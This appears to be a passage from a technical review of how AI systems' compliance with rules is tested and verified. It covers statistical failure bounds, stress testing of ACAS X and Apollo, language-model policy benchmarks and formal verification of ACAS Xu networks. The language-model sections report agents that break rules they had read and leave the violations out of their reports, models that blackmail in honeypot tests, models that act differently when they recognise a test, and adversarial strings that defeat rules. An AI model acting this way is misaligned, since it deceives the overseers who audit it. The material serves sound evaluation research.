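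Faster computers have weakened one part of the 1993 argument. ACAS X makes one decision per second, so three billion hours contain about 10¹³ decisions. One of Julian and Kochenderfer's small networks needs about 6,000 arithmetic operations for each decision. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion operations per second could do the network's calculations in about two hours, although simulating the aircraft would take much longer. The simulator is now the harder problem, because three billion simulated hours without a failure limit the failure rate only in simulated traffic. To extend that limit to real traffic, an auditor would have to know that the simulator omits nothing that causes even one failure in a billion hours. Confirming this by observation would again take billions of hours of flight.

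### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials. A tester can draw simulated encounters independently, but successive moments of one journey are usually related. A camera that takes ten pictures per second produces 36,000 an hour, but these are not independent trials, because glare that hides a sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyzes an aircraft emergency braking system in which a network detects "no entry" signs during taxiing. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in seven or more of the 12 is about 5 in 100,000, which is within the limit of 20 in 100,000. But if the network always succeeds or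 fails on all 12 images together, the chance of missing the sign is 10 percent, about 2,000 times higher. The real figure is probably between these two. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and uses the calculation that assumes independence only to set the network's accuracy requirement. Verifying that the system meets the requirement needs a method that accounts for the relationship between images.

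Test conditions must also match conditions in use. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results for one version of ACAS Xa on several sets of simulated encounters. The software had 1.7 near midair collisions per 10,000 encounters in one set, 3.6 in another and 187 in a third. The hundredfold difference came from the choice of encounters, so a failure rate describes a policy in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

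The policy must not change either. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except by running it again for a long time. Retraining a network is a bigger problem because it can alter every weight, including those that produce actions the developer did not mean to change. The count of clean trials then has to restart at zero, so a developer who retrains every month never has more than a month of field evidence for the current version. The calculation also assumes that the policy behaves the same in tests as in use, which is doubtful for language models that can recognize a test.

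### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way for regulators to certify AI systems statistically. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and defines the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then estimates the system's failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's weights. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit.

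RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generates many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a danger threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true average for the category.

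RoMA can report probabilities much smaller than 3/n because it uses a normal distribution. For example, the wrong scores on 1,000 altered images might average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A danger threshold of 0.4 is then six standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution exceeds that about once in a billion times. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 percent from the same images. RoMA's estimate is three million times lower because it assumes that the distribution keeps its shape far beyond the observed scores. RoMA tests for normality, but 1,000 scores provide little evidence about events that happen once in a billion times.

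Hoeffding's inequality then removes much of the apparent gain because it requires so many samples. Levy and Perl suggest using it to calculate how many samples are needed for a limit of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence. Guaranteeing that the sample average is within one in a billion of the true value would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, whereas the 99 percent version of the rule of three would take 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

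Their worked example, a network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. Its limit of one in a billion comes from aviation, where it applies per hour, but gRoMA estimates a probability per altered image. If a camera supplied ten images per second and each counted as a separate trial, one failure per billion images could mean one about every 28,000 hours. The example also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so the tester has to count errors on unaltered images separately.

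The proposal still depends on all the assumptions behind the rule of three. RoMA draws its alterations independently, but that doesn't make successive images on a real road independent. The sample must still represent the conditions of use, and Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material change to the system or its operating conditions. They also warn that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The proposal also assumes normality, which often fails when the alterations are typing errors in text given to a language model.

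There is some evidence that the tools estimate larger probabilities well. On ACAS Xu networks small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This accuracy could be useful for a limit of 5 percent, but it doesn't validate an estimate of one in a billion. The first stage of the proposal is useful even without these tools, because it requires a regulator to state publicly how much failure is acceptable.

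### Searching for near midair collisions

Most random tests cover situations that the policy handles easily. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues applied to prototypes of ACAS X, looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. It chooses events that the simulator would otherwise generate at random. In the collision avoidance tests, these were mainly changes in how the pilots flew before receiving an advisory. The search received a reward for causing a near midair collision, a penalty that grew with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, and a further penalty for unlikely maneuvers, which discouraged it from causing collisions through unrealistic flying.

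The researchers chose the moves using Monte Carlo tree search. It tried sequences of maneuvers, kept a running estimate of how promising each early choice was, and spent more time on the better ones while still trying some of the others. The researchers did not need to see inside ACAS X, which they had received from the FAA as a compiled program, so they could have tested a neural network the same way.

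The search found near midair collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an advisory. One aircraft then began to climb from below the other, and a reversal came too late. Some of the three-aircraft cases exposed a coordination fault. Each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to follow the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

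The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and then for the reverse. Using 2,700 starting positions for each search, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. A regulator could use the same method to compare a network with the table it imitates, or a retrained network with the previous version. This would help find new failures even when the average result had not changed.

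### Searching for traffic violations

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to traffic law. The team wrote Chinese traffic rules in signal temporal logic and tested Baidu's Apollo driving software against them in a simulator. Their program first works out the different ways to break a rule. For the rule "whenever A or B is true, C must be true", it looks separately for a case with A but not C and a case with B but not C. A car can break the yellow-light rule, for example, by failing to stop when it has room or by hesitating after it has reached the stop line.

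The program then generates test scenarios with a genetic algorithm. It runs a group of scenarios, uses robustness scores to find which came closest to each kind of violation, and combines and alters those to make the next group. It can move other vehicles and pedestrians or change their speeds, the weather and the time of day. Once it finds one kind of violation, it concentrates on the kinds it has not yet found.

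Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules that the researchers tested, and 173 of the generated test cases ended in accidents. In one case, the car hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop but hurried through the light and caused an accident. The simulator told Apollo the true positions of other road users, so its cameras and object detectors could not have caused these violations, and a test of the complete car might find more.

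Some results depend on how Sun and colleagues interpreted the law. Chinese law does not set a time limit for moving off at a yellow light, so they chose two time steps. A car that waited slightly longer would violate their formula but perhaps not the law. They could express 57 of the 60 relevant rules but test only 24, mostly because the simulator lacked features such as railway crossings. They could not test any of the 12 highway rules. More recent tests, such as those by Jian and colleagues, have used real roads for scenarios designed to provoke violations.

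### Why a search gives no failure rate

In tests of ACAS X, a search found at least one near midair collision from 18 percent of starting positions, with up to 2,000 attempts at each. That share is not the failure rate across encounters, because a better search would have raised it without any change to ACAS X. In the largest of the random simulations that Lee and colleagues list, a later version of ACAS Xa had a near midair collision in about 0.04 percent of encounters. The 173 accidents in the Apollo tests also don't give a failure rate, because the program deliberately produced more scenarios like those that had come close to a violation.

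An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. When Lee and colleagues' search found no collision from a starting position, they could not tell whether no collision was possible or the search had missed one. The rule of three does not help, because a search's attempts are neither independent nor drawn from ordinary traffic.

Testers who make some situations more common in a test can still estimate the real failure rate if they know exactly how much more common they made each one. Suppose a test makes a sudden maneuver 100 times as common as it is in real traffic, and 50 of 10,000 random runs end in a collision, all involving that maneuver. Each collision counts as one hundredth, so the estimated rate is 0.5 in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, can save a lot of computing time. But its accuracy depends on the estimate of how common the maneuver really is, and it can miss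 failures whose causes the tester did not think to make more common.

The lack of a failure rate doesn't matter for a rule that allows no exceptions. For a rule that allows rare failures, a search can still show developers what to fix and help regulators choose which situations to study more closely.

### Coverage measures for networks

LawBreaker tracks which parts of the specification its tests have exercised. Ordinary code coverage reveals little about a neural network, so other researchers have tried to measure how much of the network their tests have exercised.

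In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Their program searched for inputs that made several networks trained for the same task disagree and that activated units earlier tests had not. It found thousands of errors, including cases in which slight changes in lighting made a driving network steer toward a guardrail.

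Full neuron coverage can be very easy to achieve. The hand-built alerting network from the first section has seven ReLU units, and two tests are enough to show each one both on and off. An intruder 20 seconds away, with expected misses of 1,000 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, activates all seven, and the network correctly alerts. An intruder 60 seconds away and far off both horizontally and vertically activates none, and the network correctly doesn't alert. However, the network still fails to alert at 34.8 seconds, when the rule requires it to.

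In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening proposed stricter criteria modeled on MC/DC. One criterion applies to a pair of units in consecutive layers. The tests must include two inputs between which the unit in the earlier layer switches on or off, the unit in the later layer also switches, and no other unit in the earlier layer switches.

In the alerting network, the criterion can be applied to the unit ReLU(34 − t) and the final score. A suitable pair of tests uses an intruder with expected misses of 5,950 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, at 34.6 seconds in the first test and 33 in the second. The ReLU unit is off in the first test and on in the second, and the score rises from 0 to 0.5. The rule requires an alert in both tests, but the network gives none because the score never exceeds 0.5. Any pair that meets the criterion for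 these two units will reveal this fault.

The criterion works well here because each unit in the first layer corresponds to a threshold near a wall of the box. A trained network's units usually don't correspond to thresholds in this way, so a unit may switch at an input far from any boundary in the rule. Tests that cover every pair of units in neighboring layers could also miss nearly all of the combinations of units being on or off. Julian and Kochenderfer's small network has a manageable 2,725 such pairs, but its 125 hidden units have about 4 × 10³⁷ possible combinations. Many of these can never occur, but each one that does can give the network a different formula for its scores.

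Experiments have not supported the idea that tests with higher coverage find more faults. In 2019, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao reported in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that, for natural inputs, a test set's coverage was not strongly correlated with the number of errors it found. They suggested that earlier successes came mainly from searching for inputs that fool a network, and that coverage contributed little. This could also explain the results of *DeepXplore*, which searched for disagreement and coverage together.

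In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly by generating tests with and without a push for higher neuron coverage. The tests generated with the push detected fewer defects, used less natural inputs, and produced outputs that favored some answers over others. Both studies mainly used image-processing networks, so the results may not fully apply to a small network with three numerical inputs.

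When coverage is low, a tester can look for realistic situations that activate the units no test has reached and add them to the test set. High coverage provides little evidence of compliance, because tests can activate every unit without including the situations where the network gives wrong answers.

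## Experiments on language models given written rules

A language model can receive its rules as text. For example, a shop can put its refund policy in the prompt and expect the model to apply it to every customer. The collision avoidance networks had no such input, so they had to learn all of the right behavior in training. An auditor can change one sentence of the policy in a language model's prompt and see whether the behavior changes, without retraining the model. The auditor can also ask the model what the policy requires, but a correct answer is only weak evidence of compliance, because a model can quote a rule and still break it.

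### Early tests

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RuLES, a set of 14 text scenarios with 19 rules, such as never repeating a secret key. Some test messages are unrelated to the rule, some are direct requests to break it, and others use tricks such as announcing that the rule has changed. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but most of the more than 100 other models failed a significant share of the tests. Attacks made the results much worse. Vicuna 7B, a small open model, passed 69.6 percent of the tests that directly requested a prohibited action, but only 17 percent once the researchers added a string of characters optimized to make it fail.

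Short programs check the replies in RuLES, so the results do not depend on anyone's judgment. However, the programs are very literal, so a model told to keep the password "Open Sesame" secret passes even if it prints "open sesame".

The right answer in RuLES depends only on the latest message, but under a business policy it also depends on customer records and on what has already happened. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as customer service agents for a shop and an airline. The agents can use tools, which are programs that look up or change records, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the only result that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, succeeded in 61.2 percent of retail tasks and 35.2 percent of airline tasks.

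A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may follow a rule on one run and break it on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. If it succeeds on c of n tries, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. An agent that succeeds on three of four tries scores 75 percent for one try, 50 percent for two and zero for all four. The benchmark averages these scores over its tasks.

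GPT-4o solved an average of 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single try, but fewer than 25 percent in all eight tries. The second figure would also have been 61 percent if the agent had solved the same tasks every time, and about 2 percent if it had had a 61 percent chance of solving each task on every try. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

These scores do not measure how often agents break the rules. Of the 36 GPT-4o failures the researchers examined, only about a quarter came from misunderstanding the policy or the domain, while more than half involved wrong details, such as the wrong item or price. A run can also succeed despite a violation, as when an agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the right state.

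A model may succeed at a task without using the policy. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's retail score only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, because common sense was enough for most tasks. Its airline score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent, which is much stronger evidence that the model had been using the written rules.

### One try and every try

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* that leading models now routinely pass 80 percent of the older τ-bench tasks on the first try. Sierra has since made the rules harder to find. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank with 698 documents, in which a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. The best model in the initial tests, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5 percent of single tries. When the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the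 best score was still only 39.7 percent, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

Newer models still score lower when they must succeed on every try than when they must succeed on one. *E-Bench* (2026) reports the same gap, though it tests whether agents can make exact changes in software products and does not focus on policies.

| Test | Model | One try | Every try |
|---|---|---|---|
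| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Under 25% (8 tries) |
| τ-Knowledge, bank | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 tries) |
| E-Bench | Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% (3 tries) |

The models in the table can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and the number of tries differ, and newer models may do better. Even so, a single clean run gives little assurance that the next one will be clean. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

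An agent can be consistent without complying with its rules. Rabanser and colleagues score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that breaks the same rule every time is therefore perfectly consistent. The researchers leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

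### Breaking a rule after reading it

More recent tests check the full record of an agent's actions as well as the result. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) turns regulations into executable rules and applies them to every step. Under pressure, agents often still completed their tasks, but their compliance fell sharply. Appeals to authority caused violations most reliably. *MANTRA* (2026) ran 285 tasks five times on each of six models, and no model reached very high compliance with the written procedures. *PROBE* (2026) trains a separate model to search for conversations in which an agent breaks its policy, including those in which the agent completes the task. As with adaptive stress testing, the share of searches that succeed does not measure how often violations occur in ordinary use.

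*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents break rules they have already read. It simulates seven organizations, with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, a user hands over a task and leaves, and the agent can finish it only by breaking a rule the user has no authority to waive. For example, two people must sign off on each payment, and the company's software shows only one has. To comply, the agent must do part of the work and report back.

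The researchers put the same rule in either the user's instructions or an internal document and kept everything else the same. They also ran each task with and without pressure to finish, which consisted of instructions not to stop early and up to six automatic reminders. The table gives the average share of runs in which 12 open models broke the rule.

| Location of the rule | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
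|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure violated document rules, they had opened the relevant section before first using a work tool in 98.3 percent of cases. A language model that reviewed 98 of these violations found that the agent had written the rule in its reasoning in 87 of them. The agents most often justified violations by citing the user's goal. Their final reports often left out the violation, so an auditor who read only the reports would have missed many violations.

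Every scenario forces a conflict and nobody is available to give permission, so these percentages probably overstate violations in ordinary office work. The effect of the rule's location is more certain, because the researchers compared matched tasks and all 12 models broke rules more often when the rules were in documents. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1 percent of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7 percent. Some weaker models may look compliant because they fail to do the work. For example, the small model gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool. The researchers therefore included versions of each task in which the action was allowed.

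Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases in which an agent breaks a rule because it sees ordinary business data but not the information that makes an action forbidden. If a policy bans sending confidential files outside the company, and the file tool does not show which files are confidential, the agent could understand the policy perfectly and still break it. An auditor should count these cases separately because the remedy is to give the agent the missing information or have a separate program block the action.

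### Policies with more than one reading

Some apparent violations come from the wording of the policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 gaps and ambiguities in the airline and retail policies of a later version of τ-bench. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows them in higher cabins, and it lets customers upgrade any reservation to a higher cabin. It has no rule on whether a basic economy customer may upgrade and then change the flight. The benchmark accepts only one answer, so it marks an agent wrong for reading the policy the other way.

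These problems affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1 percent of its runs on those seven and 64.5 percent on the rest. Part of that gap comes from the method, because Cao confirmed a task as affected only if an agent had failed it at least once. Still, the text is plainly ambiguous. The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged, and in two of the tasks they gave opposite answers to the upgrade question.

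The retail policy also had gaps, but none affected the results. Under one rule, certain tools "can only be called once per order", but the policy doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. The agent never has to interpret this rule because the software rejects any further change to an order after a successful one. A company can remove some ambiguity by having its tools enforce a rule, but someone has to decide what the rule means first.

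### Audits against developers' specifications

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against such documents. They generated 20 prompts for each statement in a document and asked a language model whether each response complied.

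For their main scores, the researchers used each developer's own model as the judge, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged this way. Anthropic's model complied 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent. For Google, the researchers used 2022 rules written for an earlier chatbot called Sparrow, so that score does not show that Google's newer models broke rules written for them. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad responses, so none of the scores estimates compliance in everyday use.

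A model and a judge may misunderstand a rule in the same way, which would raise the model's score. Judges can also read rules too literally. Under one OpenAI statement, the model should respond to dangerous situations with a disclaimer and generic advice. Judges marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could have prevented the harm the statement was about.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the specifications themselves by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models gave substantially different answers in more than 70,000 cases.

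Three models then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five failed in 0.7 percent of the cases where they had given similar answers, and in 9.7 percent of the cases where they had disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all violate a specification, it may not permit any answer. For example, under OpenAI's specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid providing dangerous information. Some requests could serve either research or harm, so a model breaks one of these principles whether it helps or refuses.

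The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1 percent of responses and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5 percent of the same responses. On average, two judges agreed about 72 percent of the time. Judges that flagged responses at random, at the average rate of 40 percent, would agree 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

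kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 would mean that the judges agreed perfectly. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because it left out established science. An auditor who reports a compliance rate therefore needs to name the judge and show how the rate changes with a different one.

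### Training on cases like the test

Even a well-designed test can lose its value if developers train on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with older Claude models at Anthropic. Their tests were honeypots, fictional situations that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar situations lowered the rate to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behavior lowered it to about 3 percent, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

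However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit. The researchers warn that this kind of training can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas the users faced produced a similar improvement on the honeypots and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also had the best overall score on the audit.

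The honeypots test general ethical conduct, but the same thing could happen with a business policy. If a regulator publishes 100 refund cases and a developer trains on thousands of similar ones, a perfect score may not carry over to other kinds of cases. Test cases can also leak. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed an agent's results because its worked examples included cases from the test.

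Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which could have taught them to recite it without following it. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, but this correlation across models does not show that a model will follow every rule it can recite. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different specification, then gave both identical examples of good behavior. The models could end up with different values, so an auditor who examined only the examples could not have predicted the difference.

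The usual defense is a held-out audit, which uses tests the developer has not seen. These tests should differ in kind from the public ones, because new versions of the same scenario might not have revealed the problem at Anthropic. If the developer then trains on the failures, the auditor needs new tests.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 percent of real cases and unrecognized tests, but in only 1 percent of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes four out of five tests, an auditor would measure a violation rate of 2.8 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). Running more tests would tighten the confidence bounds around 2.8 percent but would not bring the estimate closer to the real rate of 10 percent.

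A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. In another of their honeypots, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This shows that details with no bearing on the right action can change the result, though it doesn't measure how often the model recognized a test.

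An agent that can run commands could also investigate the test, for example by looking for the scoring program. *Unfinished-Bench* runs its agents without internet access and keeps the tool records on a separate server. It scores them on those records and on the final state of the data, so an agent cannot pass just by writing a reassuring report.

Realistic scenarios give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. *Unfinished-Bench* includes 1,301 simulated employees and more than 8,000 chat messages, though its automatic reminders and absent managers could still suggest a test. An auditor can run two versions of each case, one with an obvious sign that it is a test, and compare the violation rates. A difference shows that the model's behavior depends on whether the situation looks like a test. If the rates are the same, the sign may have no effect, or the model may have recognized both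 versions as tests.

An auditor can avoid the problem by sampling work that the agent has already done for real customers. Zhang and colleagues drew partly on real use by building their artificial requests from 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. A full audit would compare the agent's actual tool use with the policy, but it would require access to private records and would find violations only after they had happened.

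A simple random sample might also contain very few relevant cases. If a bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and a rule on frozen accounts applies to 200 of them, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about two. The auditor should use the bank's database to find all 200 and check those. The agent's own records could omit some, just as a car's record omits a school bus that the car failed to recognize.

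## Evidence from mathematical proof: formal verification of neural networks

Testing shows what a policy does only in the cases tried. Formal verification can cover every case in a stated range of inputs. A program called a verifier proves that a network has a certain property throughout the range, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. The method has worked best on small networks whose inputs are physical quantities, such as those that approximate the lookup table of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

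### Covering every input

Consider a tiny network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose y must never exceed 1. A tester could try 1,000 values of x without finding a violation, but there are infinitely many others. Interval arithmetic covers them all at once. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each at most 1, so their sum y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows both terms to equal 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

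Splitting on the sign of x removes the problem:

```
if x ≥ 0:   y = x + 0     so y ≤ 1
if x ≤ 0:   y = 0 + (−x)  so y ≤ 1
```

In each of the two cases, every ReLU either always passes its input through or always outputs zero, so the network reduces to a single linear formula. The two cases include every input, so the property holds.

Every ReLU unit with an undecided sign doubles the number of cases, so ten such units give 1,024 combinations and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations can never occur, and bounds often determine a unit's sign without a split. For example, if x ranged only from 0.2 to 1, the first unit would always be on and the second always off. A good verifier therefore tries to avoid most of the splits.

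No known method is fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. They showed how to turn 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a question about a network. The problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate the clause:

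clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

Each clause gives 1 if at least one of its parts is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for n clauses can output n only if a single choice of values satisfies them all. If a verifier could always decide whether such a network can output n in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size), every other problem in the class NP could also be decided in polynomial time. This argument concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. It also does not determine how long the hardest cases must take.

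Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the input and looking at the output, but a proof that no counterexample exists cannot be checked so simply.

### Solver-based search

To test a property, a verifier searches for an input that violates it. It combines the input range, the network's arithmetic and the opposite of the required output into one set of conditions. If no input satisfies all of them, the property holds.

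Without the ReLUs, these conditions would be linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm called simplex usually solves quickly. Reluplex extends simplex to handle ReLUs. It gives each unit one variable for its total input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU. Suppose it searches the small network above for an input with y = 1.5. It might start by setting the two units' outputs to 1 and 0.5. The first requires x = 1 and the second requires x = −0.5, so correcting one unit's variables makes the other's inconsistent. After correcting the same unit five times, Reluplex splits the search into two cases by the sign of that unit's input. In both cases, y cannot exceed 1, which proves that no input with y = 1.5 exists.

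Each split also tightens the bounds on other units. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units determined the signs of the rest. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved every query in 93 seconds or less, while the best of the others solved three.

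Marabou is a later verifier from the same line of research. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) combined it with a method that first merges some of a network's units. Merging can change the output only in the direction that makes the property harder to satisfy, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the method restores some of the merged units and tries again. Marabou alone solved only 35 of 90 ACAS Xu queries with 20 hours allowed for each.

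### Bound propagation with branching

Interval arithmetic gave a weak bound in the example because it ignored the fact that both terms depend on the same x. Bound propagation keeps track of this by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For x from −1 to 1, a line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends lies on or above it everywhere:

```
ReLU(x)  ≤ (x + 1)/2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2
y        ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1
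```

The terms in x cancel, which proves the property without any split.

Any line through zero with a slope from 0 to 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so it can serve as a lower bound, but the slope affects how tight the bound is. With slope 1 for the first term and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. With slope ½ for both, it is y ≥ x/2 − x/2 = 0, which is the true minimum of y.

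*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds on this idea. It adjusts the slopes (the α) step by step to tighten the bounds. In a large network the bounds may still be too loose, because the slack from each layer carries into the next. If so, the program splits on the sign of a unit and computes new bounds for each case, using further adjustable numbers (the β) to account for the split. It drops any case whose bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the others. Graphics processors make this much faster because they can work on many cases at once.

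### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the 45 ACAS Xu networks that had replaced a single larger one. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

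The researchers wrote ten properties. Property 3 is:

```
IF   1500 ft ≤ distance ≤ 1800 ft
AND  −0.06 ≤ direction to intruder ≤ 0.06 radians
AND  relative heading of intruder ≥ 3.10 radians
AND  own speed ≥ 980 ft/s
AND  intruder speed ≥ 960 ft/s
THEN "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

In other words, if an intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying toward the own aircraft, the network must advise a turn.

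The table gives the 2017 results and the best tools' results from the 2026 competition, which tested the first four properties on all 45 networks. The 2026 counts for each property follow the order of the competition's list of queries.

| | Property | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 45 proved |
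| 2 | For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" is not the worst action | 1 proved, 35 violated | 6 proved, 39 violated |
| 3 | For an intruder close ahead and approaching, not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
| 4 | For a slower intruder close ahead and flying away, not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
| 5 | For a near intruder approaching from the left, strong right | Proved | Proved |
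| 6 | For an intruder far enough away, "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, no strong turn | Timed out | Violated |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after a weak left, "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated | Violated |
| 9 | For a nearby intruder after a weak right, strong left | Proved | Proved |
| 10 | For a far-away intruder, "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |

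In 2017, the work on property 1 alone took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits.

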